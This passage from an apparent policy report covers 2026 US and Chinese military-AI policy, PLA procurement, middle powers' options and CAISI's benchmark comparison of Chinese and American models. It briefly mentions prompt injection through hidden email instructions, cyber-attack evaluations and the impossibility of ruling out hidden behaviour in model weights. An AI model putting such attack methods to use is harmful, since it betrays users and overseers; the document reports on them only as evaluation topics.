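Civil-liberties groups were less willing to wait. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) accused Trump of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. EPIC has a point about the wording, because a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what the law already forbids. American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant and maintain that this is legal. AI makes such records far easier to search. A defender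 of the memorandum could answer that Congress and the courts should decide what the government may collect, but that would require Congress to act.

Agencies' later rules have loosened some limits on AI and tightened others. The Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its AI policy, including its list of prohibited uses, as long as the exception is legal and consistent with wider government policy, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical for safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The guidance praises AI for making software development faster, but it is more careful than anything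 in Hegseth's January memorandum.

### Leadership as an objective, and its limits

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (August 2026) addresses how rivals will respond much more directly. It applies Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy to science and technology. In 2025 the administration said it wanted the United States to remain the most technologically advanced country, and wanted American technology and standards, especially in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". From this the 2026 strategy concludes that leadership in science and technology is "itself a national security objective".

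That phrase treats leading as the objective rather than as a means to safety. Officials then have no obvious reason to ask whether a particular lead makes the country safer, or to stop paying for one that doesn't, and any ground lost to a rival counts as a loss of security by definition.

The rest of the strategy is more selective. It seeks "clear technological superiority" in submarine warfare and space, but only "competitive advantage" in the military uses of AI and autonomy. That is a weaker phrase than "dominance", which the Action Plan and Hegseth's memorandum use. The difference may be an accident of drafting, but it fits a field where private companies sell similar products around the world and no one can hide a lead as they could in submarine warfare.

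The strategy's other argument for leading is that it guards against surprise. The White House applies this argument to AI because approaching or reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, might bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". Eisenhower founded ARPA after Sputnik for much the same reason.

Guarding against surprise is one of the better arguments for staying near the front in AI, because it doesn't require anyone to predict what AI will do for armies. A country whose researchers work with the best models will probably notice a dangerous new ability sooner and know more about defending against it. But a country slightly behind the leader would get most of this protection too. Trying to lead is also a good precaution only if it doesn't make a dangerous surprise more likely. If American efforts to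 lead push rivals to hurry, a surprise could come sooner and from a less careful laboratory.

Under the strategy, officials must take an adversary's likely responses into account when they choose what to build. They shouldn't automatically copy a rival's offensive weapons when a cheaper defence would do. They should also avoid contests in which a rival can answer each American move with less effort and so drain American resources. The White House would like to draw rivals into such contests, for instance by building strike weapons that push them to spend money on air defence.

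The strategy also includes mutual restraint, on the grounds that it can deny rivals an advantage while saving money for higher priorities. Officials are supposed to use continuing assessments to decide where to compete for an advantage, where to deny one to others and where restraint serves American interests. The White House attaches two conditions, that the United States stay ready to respond if others break an agreement and that it compete directly wherever necessary. Its examples of restraint are all long-standing weapons bans, and it doesn't name any use of AI as a candidate for it.

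American diplomacy since August suggests that officials aren't considering broad restraint on AI. On 23 September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid creating new international bodies that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. This doesn't strictly contradict the strategy, because two rivals can agree to limit something without creating an international body. But nobody in the administration has publicly said what such an agreement on AI might cover.

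### The autonomous-weapons directive and the autumn's new bodies

The revised directive on autonomous weapons was the most closely watched of the June orders. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that a weapon has performed well under realistic conditions. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. This applies to new kinds of weapon and to existing ones whose algorithms, missions or targets have changed substantially. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot, though many people believe it does.

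The approval rule for changed algorithms could conflict with the January memorandum. If a weapon relies on a model that its vendor replaces every few months, officials have to decide which updates count as a substantial change. A strict reading would make Hegseth's 30-day schedule impossible for such weapons, while under a loose one the system in use could differ from the one senior officials approved.

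Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* warned that the update might radically change the American approach to AI warfare. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favoured a narrower revision and noted that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. The 3 September deadline appears to have passed without a published revision.

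The administration meanwhile created new organisations for the weapons themselves. In July, Hegseth put one manager, who reports directly to the department's leadership, in charge of unmanned systems, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. New commands are rare; the United States has 11 combatant commands and last added one in 2019, for space, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

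The command doesn't exist yet, but it is supposed to grow out of a programme called Project Agincourt by 1 October 2027. In a letter of 19 October, two officials said the Pentagon would use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop. Commanders in Europe and the Pacific would each choose their own mix. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the officials promised that nobody would declare the systems "ready on paper". The third link in the chain is whether adoption makes forces more effective, and this plan addresses it better than the January memorandum's measures of speed do. The officials didn't say in the letter when operational testing will begin.

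The day before Hegseth's announcement, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in new official documents. National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* explains that the legal meaning is the same for now, so the new term also covers ordinary prediction software. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* presents the change as an attempt to improve AI's public image when 71% of Americans in one poll wanted stricter guardrails. A second order that day set up America.gov, a website where people can use AI to find federal services.

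Also on 29 September, AI executives at the White House signed a commitment to police their own models better. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former financial regulator, leads it. Its first stated purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to Trump's announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

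The force must also report to Trump within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force's charter raises the possibility of a law requiring AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a law would be a departure from self-policing. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force can't replace enforceable rules. The force may also struggle to recommend anything that slows American companies, since its first job is to keep them ahead.

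### The defence bill for 2027

Congress has to fund much of this. Each year it passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and approves programmes, and a separate bill that provides the money. The administration asked for about $1.45 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that the request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure and $53.6 billion to expand drone production. The AI sum is more than twice the total Stanford HAI counted for federal AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. If Congress agreed, the government would own a good deal of computing power instead of renting almost all of it.

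But the administration asked for both sums through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a party pass spending with a simple majority in the Senate. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Republicans therefore have only a few weeks to approve the money on their own. Republican-led House appropriators had already called the plan "risky and uncoordinated". Republicans on the Senate committee moved nearly $69 billion of the requests into the ordinary spending bill, but that bill has only $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them.

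The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* is more critical of American forces than Hegseth's memorandum. The committee praised the troops' skill and advanced weapons in the 2026 operations, but it also found shortages of munitions and industrial capacity, slow buying of new technology, and "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" in training and doctrine. Access to the newest AI model within 30 days would help with only some of these problems.

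In mid-November the authorisation bill was still unfinished, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain. The biggest disputes were over total spending and military action against Iran, so AI was unlikely to decide the outcome. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported that Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected Congress to settle the policy and spending bills at the same time. The government would shut down on 11 December if lawmakers failed to agree on funding.

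The delay also affects the rules for autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026. Such rules usually become law through the annual defence bill. Until they do, the defence secretary can rewrite most of Directive 3000.09 without Congress's consent.

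## How do China, and countries that cannot lead, link AI to defence?

China's government also wants to lead the world in AI, but it started by admitting that China was behind. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The council called AI a strategic technology and wrote that the major developed countries were already using it to become more competitive and protect their security, so China had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". The council wanted China to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

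The council acknowledged that China, though second in numbers of AI papers and patents, lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Most of the plan is about using AI in factories, farms, hospitals, courts and care for the elderly, though the council also hoped for a "first-mover advantage", which sounds like the strong claim. The plan's main numerical targets are for the size of the industry. By 2030 the core AI industry was to exceed a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time), and related industries ten times that. Only one paragraph deals with cooperation between civilian and military AI. In it the council told universities, companies and arms makers to work together regularly, to share AI technology in both directions, and to apply it to command decisions, war-gaming and equipment.

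Later policy emphasises use even more. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council aimed for AI devices and agents to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Defence is not among the plan's six priority areas.

Chinese developers help to spread AI by publishing their models' weights and charging little. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a cycle in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which leads to wider adoption. By March 2026 the sharing platform Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Chinese firms took this approach partly because American export controls keep the best chips from them. According to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), they concentrated on "good enough" open models, which businesses and government services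 across China now use although the models trail the best American ones by some months. This policy fits Jeffrey Ding's theory that countries rise by spreading technology, but China's government may be following it only because the country has too few chips.

### Intelligentised warfare

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describes its modernisation in three stages, which Stokes (2024) explained in testimony to a commission of the US Congress. Mechanisation means fielding modern equipment, informatisation means linking it to networks such as satellite navigation, and intelligentisation means bringing AI and other new technologies into the whole force. For example, a mechanised artillery battery has self-propelled guns. Once informatised, it receives a target's coordinates from a drone over a network. In an intelligentised battery, software would find the target in the drone's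 video and suggest which gun should fire.

Xi Jinping, China's leader, wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to "basically complete" its modernisation by 2035 and become a "world-class" force by the middle of the century. The Chinese government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Since 2020, the Communist Party has told the PLA to pursue three stages of modernisation at once, which are mechanisation, informatisation (the use of networked information systems) and intelligentisation (the use of AI).

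*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 59 articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. It reports that these writers saw AI as a unique opportunity to catch up with the United States militarily or overtake it, though many worried that the PLA was behind in developing and fielding it. AI appeals to a country trying to catch up because it might upset the existing ranking of armed forces, whereas American officials want to lead in AI partly to preserve that ranking.

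### Who supplies the PLA

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of making civilian firms and universities serve military needs. It reverses an approach from 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy, partly in the hope that competition would improve an inefficient arms industry. Cities wrote their own versions, such as the *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*, which CSET translated. Officials now use the phrase less in public, for unclear reasons, but their goals haven't changed.

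Some Americans write as if the policy had already succeeded. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, contrast the Pentagon's trouble using frontier models with a "tight integration between AI companies and the PLA". All three work with Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Evidence from Chinese contracts is more mixed.

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, gathered 2,857 notices in which the PLA announced the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked some of the models' work by hand. They defined AI broadly, including drones, virtual reality and logistics systems. 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. They looked closely at the 338 that had won two or more, after crediting subsidiaries'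 contracts to their parent organisations where they could identify them.

| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| State-owned firms | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

The values cover only contracts with a published price, and the figure of 410 is an estimate from the study's averages. On these numbers, private vendors won just under half of the contracts that went to repeat winners, but only about a quarter of the money. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. Their share of all 2,857 contracts is unknown, because the researchers didn't classify organisations that won only once.

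The older suppliers still lead. Eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties. The state electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, while the most successful private vendor, the speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital, won 20. It is also hard to say which Chinese firms are private. Sichuan Tengden sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone, one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying a complete weapon system. But its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and two regional governments invested in it.

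Private vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for and state firms 63%, which McFaul and colleagues take as a sign of real competition. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the notices name only the three most competitive bidders and the sample includes only organisations that won at least twice. Private firms that bid repeatedly and always lost are therefore left out.

Military-civil fusion has brought many civilian firms into the PLA's supply chain, but mostly for small jobs. The contracts with published prices came to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. Secret contracts may follow a different pattern. The number of contract notices grew by a fifth between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. The PLA was already relying on young private firms in 2021, when CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*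 described the practice.

### Open-weight models in the PLA

An army can use an open-weight model without a contract with the developer. A PLA unit can download a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and pay a small firm to install it on a closed network. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of documents from a six-month period in which the PLA requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private firms won most of the contracts. Reuters put the number of tenders that year at about a dozen, according to Taiwan News. Both numbers are small for a procurement site that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

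The PLA's requests cover a wide range of tasks. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes one unit that wanted DeepSeek to translate documents, extract key information and analyse flight paths. Other units wanted it to control groups of unmanned vehicles, support "psychological attack", or add "intelligent penetration" to a cyber training range. Many requests set short development times, which allow quick and fairly cheap experiments, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (Baptista and Potkin, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled a DeepSeek-powered support vehicle that drives itself at 50 kilometres per hour.

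Two committees of the US House of Representatives added more examples in November 2026, summarised in ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The PLA has explored using several Chinese models on isolated networks to write software, and is interested in using AI for medical records. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit repeatedly visited the headquarters of Zhipu, another leading developer, though nobody has disclosed what they discussed. The committees' chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work, so they had a reason to stress the military connection.

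All this is much better evidence of what PLA units want than of which AI systems work or how many soldiers use them. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that public documents can't show how widely the PLA has adopted AI.

The PLA also wants American technology. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware. One laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to run DeepSeek and Qwen, although American export controls cover these chips. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged that the PLA very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI in intelligence work. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* reports that PLA-linked researchers have also trained small models on the outputs of American ones.

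McFaul and Bresnick conclude that limiting Chinese companies' access to American chips will also slow the PLA. That is probably true of the most demanding uses. But translating documents or sorting reports doesn't require the newest model, and export controls can't take back the model weights that PLA units already have.

Chinese military writers have doubts too. In the 59 articles, they worried about whether AI systems would be trustworthy, whether networks would be secure and whether communications would survive an intense war. CSET reports that they also thought the PLA was weak at collecting and managing data, building high-end sensors and testing. Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small unmanned vehicles. The more compact V3 reasoned less deeply, and its choices of target were sometimes unstable or over-aggressive. Others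 pointed to uneven delays, small test samples and the risk of leaks. Supporters at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology answered one of these worries by arguing that an efficient model can run on the drone itself and keep working when jamming cuts its connection.

The data problem may have a political cause. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, studied the PLA's daily newspaper, which has long promised that people will stay in charge. The number of its articles affirming that a commander must make the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, according to UNIAN's Ukrainian summary, *Китай хоче замінити генералів штучним інтелектом, і це рецепт катастрофи*. Meanwhile, Xi has purged many of the most senior commanders. Lim argues that frightened officers exaggerate how ready their units are, and that AI trained on their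 reports would make false figures look objective. Outsiders can hardly test this claim, but it is a good reason to doubt that better models alone would make the PLA more effective.

### What countries that cannot lead can do

Most countries cannot afford to compete for the lead in frontier AI. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, reports that American companies received about 75% of the world's venture capital investment in AI in 2025. The European Union received 6%, and Britain and China 5% each, although China's government also invests heavily. The largest American technology companies spent at least $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year, roughly 70% of what EU countries together spent on defence.

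The gap in defence technology is smaller but still large. The United States invests about three times as much in it as NATO's European members combined. Venture-backed defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion between January and October 2025, more than double the total for all of 2024. EU venture investment in dual-use AI grew by about 80% in a year.

The easiest choice is to use an ally's models. Britain has long depended on an ally for its most important weapon. It builds its own nuclear warheads and submarines, but its Trident missiles come from a pool it shares with the US Navy. France builds its own missiles and pays more for its independence. But an ally's government may cut off access. In early 2025 the Trump administration threatened to end Ukraine's access to the Starlink satellite network, and briefly had an American company stop supplying it with satellite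 images, while pressing it to sign a minerals deal. Other governments took notice, because three American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market. In a March 2026 poll, 86% of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington would suddenly restrict their access to critical technology.

Other countries are paying for national systems. The Dutch defence ministry is building its own cloud for classified data, and the Dutch company ASML invested €1.3 billion in the French developer Mistral, citing Europe's autonomy. India set up a technology fund in 2025 and expanded iDEX, a programme for defence start-ups, after a clash with Pakistan in which Indian high-tech systems seemed to underperform. Bego calls the extra cost a "sovereignty premium". Buyers may pay more for a less mature product, and they still don't become fully independent. National models usually run on chips from the American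 company Nvidia, and Bego expects some of Europe's military dependencies to take over a decade to replace. She thinks only China might achieve full self-sufficiency.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose measuring this independence by dividing the computing power a country itself controls by all the computing power it can use, and doing the same for frontier models. A country with two units of computing power at home and eight rented abroad would score 0.2. Cancelling the foreign contracts would raise its score to 1 but remove four-fifths of its capacity. Clancy and Naugle therefore measure national power separately. A government that pursues independence for its own sake could weaken its forces.

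A country can also specialise in something that others need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and no other company yet makes a replacement. South Korean companies make most of the special memory that AI chips use. Specialising gives a small country bargaining power, but the leading country wants a say in how the small country uses it. The United States has led restrictions on exports of ASML's most advanced machines since 2019. China responded by funding a programme to build its own, so using the advantage also reduces how long it lasts.

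Adapting an open-weight model is the cheapest way to keep control. Clancy and Naugle compare AI to air power, where a country that buys foreign aircraft always relies on the supplier. The comparison fits cloud services better than downloaded models, because a downloaded model needs no spare parts and its developer can't take it back. But the country still depends on the developer for new versions, which the developer may decide not to publish. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule out hidden behaviour. An American ally that used a Chinese model in its command systems could also expect trouble with the US government.

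South Korea combines several of these options. It develops its own AI models, makes memory chips and relies on the United States for protection. The threat from North Korea has kept it ready for war, and its government has steered large corporations and technology firms into military production. It now exports weapons to Asia, Europe and the Middle East.

### Is good enough enough?

Most of these governments act as if the modest claim were true. They want AI in their armed forces and fear going without it, but few are trying to have the best models. Bego expects smaller countries to do better at spreading and applying AI than at inventing it, especially if investors lose faith in the most expensive models. Her paper deliberately leaves out how well AI works in battle, so it shows what governments are willing to settle for but not whether that would be enough in a war.

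Some governments value a reliable supplier above the best product. After the threats over Starlink, orders rose for OneWeb, a much less mature European satellite network. Taiwan also turned to OneWeb for backup communications in case of an invasion. These customers feared losing access. A country can be secure against that even if it is well behind the leader, but not if it rents its systems, however good they are. American officials rarely separate the danger of losing access from the danger of falling behind, because the United States controls most of its own supply.

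Defenders of the strong claim can reasonably reply that South Korea and most of Europe can make do with second-best AI because the United States helps to protect them. If the United States also settled for second-best AI, these countries would be less secure. Their choices are therefore weak evidence about what the United States needs.

India is a better test, because it has no such protector and two nuclear-armed rivals on its borders. It is trying to become less dependent without trying to lead. In their 2025 clash, Pakistan fought largely with Chinese-made fighters and missiles, and did well enough to alarm India without leading in any of the technology. But the clash lasted only four days, and the two countries still dispute the losses.

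How good a country's AI has to be also depends on its opponent. South Korea has to deter North Korea, which is far poorer. Ukraine, which now exports military expertise because of its drones, is fighting Russia, which doesn't lead in AI either. China is preparing for a possible war with the United States, which does lead. China has spread good-enough models more widely than almost any other country, yet PLA laboratories keep asking for banned American chips.

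## How do planners measure who is ahead?

Whether second-best AI is good enough depends partly on how far it trails the best. In the United States, the main public source on that gap is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests Chinese models and compares them with American ones. Under the 2025 Action Plan, CAISI must also track how widely people use foreign AI and look for security flaws and foreign influence in it, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

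A capability assessment usually begins with benchmarks, which are sets of tasks that evaluators can score, such as maths problems or software bugs to fix. Evaluators may also measure what a model costs to run, how often it refuses dangerous requests, and how easily an attacker can hijack it, for instance by hiding instructions in an email it reads.

Officials need different measures depending on the decisions they make. Those who restrict chip exports want to know whether the gap with China is growing, so a single figure for the gap is useful to them. It is almost no help to someone buying a model for the army, who needs to know whether the model can do a particular job and whether it will follow instructions from unauthorised people. Intelligence managers have to decide which foreign developers to watch, and threat analysts have to estimate what an enemy could do with a model that anyone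 can download.

Politicians use the results too. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, which is trying to extend the lead that CAISI measures.

### Testing DeepSeek V4 Pro

The best-documented estimate of the gap is CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May. V4 Pro is open-weight, so CAISI could run it on its own cloud servers without DeepSeek's help. CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores.

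CAISI then compared the model with American ones on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the domains, abstract reasoning and cyber (meaning hacking), had only one benchmark each.

| Domain | Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real programs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
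| Software | PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Solve expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Work out the rule behind a puzzle | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition problems | 100% | 92% | 97% |
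| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Solve competition problems | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| Overall score | | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did better than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks but finished 199 points behind it overall. It fell behind mainly on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI keeps PortBench private, and the organisation behind ARC-AGI-2 doesn't publish the puzzles used here. The hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the challenges and inferred its results on the rest.

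### From scores to months

An average of these percentages would mean little, because one benchmark may be much harder than another. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. The models are the students. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is

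p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The method therefore assumes that this ratio is the same on every task. CAISI fitted the capabilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each domain and to each benchmark within a domain.

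It then put the models' capabilities on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A lead of 200 points roughly triples the odds of success, and a lead of 400 points multiplies them by ten. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

The same lead can produce a large or small gap in scores, depending on how hard the tasks are. On tasks where DeepSeek's model succeeds 10% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 61%. On tasks where DeepSeek's model succeeds 90% of the time, it gives GPT-5.5 99%, and a reader might conclude that the models are nearly equal. The results on the three mathematics benchmarks roughly matched this second case.

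To convert the gap in scores into months, CAISI plotted each country's best publicly released models by date and found when American models had reached DeepSeek's level. CAISI put the lag at about eight months because DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out that much earlier.

The statistical error in that figure is small. If GPT-5 stood near 800 points and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 about eight months later, the American frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, equals about two weeks of progress. The choice of benchmarks affects the figure far more. Hacking and abstract reasoning, two of DeepSeek's weakest subjects, each counted as much as all three mathematics tests together.

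### The gap since May

Z.ai, also called Zhipu, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's overall capabilities level with those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber, the model matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months.

The narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may not all be real progress, because CAISI left out abstract reasoning this time. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro. The results also depend on small choices, such as the prompt. For the mathematics problems, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, and scores fell by 5 to 10% without it.

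In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it in what they called a preliminary assessment, covering only cyber. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked the model to turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. Kimi K3 didn't achieve it in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it in an average of 20.

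The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes did not publish a lag in months for Kimi K3, and its overall cyber score is based only on the browser tasks.

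UK AISI estimated in the same month that the best open-weight models were 4–7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6–10 months in 2025. In September CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The Straits Times reported in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* that NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber so far and put it about four months behind leading American systems.

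This matters to American politicians because many had treated a six-month gap as a margin of safety. In November the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China wrote in a joint report that this assumption no longer held in cybersecurity (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). CAISI's figures support them on cybersecurity but are weaker support for a general claim that China has nearly caught up.

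### Two weeks, eight months or 3%

By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI estimated a gap of eight months, and the difference comes mostly from the choice of benchmarks. Critics can fairly object that outsiders cannot check a private test, which matters more when the office that built it belongs to a government that wants to be ahead.

CAISI has a good reason to keep tests private. If tasks are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and their models then score better than they would on new work. CAISI also says that it chose the full set of benchmarks in advance, without regard to their results. Its record offers some reassurance about bias too. It reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, and in 2026 that V4 Pro cost less than its American counterpart on five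 of seven benchmarks. Independent researchers with access to PortBench could settle more of the argument.

A single overall number is harder to defend. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall and four months behind in cyber, which contradicts the formula's assumption that a model's strengths all move together. CAISI says it chose the formula because it is simple and predicts results well, and CAISI now fits a separate scale for cyber. A defence planner should probably care more about the cyber scale than about scores in competition mathematics.

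Public leaderboards often show smaller gaps. On 5 October Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, reported that Chinese models trailed US models by 3%, a record low, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) attributes the figure to LiveBench, where DeepSeek's newer V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese.

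A 3% gap in test scores doesn't necessarily mean a 3% gap in ability, and planners can't convert it into months without knowing how fast scores on that test rise. Scores also bunch together when a test contains many tasks that every good model can solve. But DeepSeek had released a new model since CAISI's evaluation, so some of the narrowing may be real.

Weeks later, another public index pointed the other way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Artificial Analysis had just changed its method, which lowered the Chinese models' scores somewhat. It also forecasts that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States closes loopholes in its chip controls and American companies make distillation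 (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) harder. The research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

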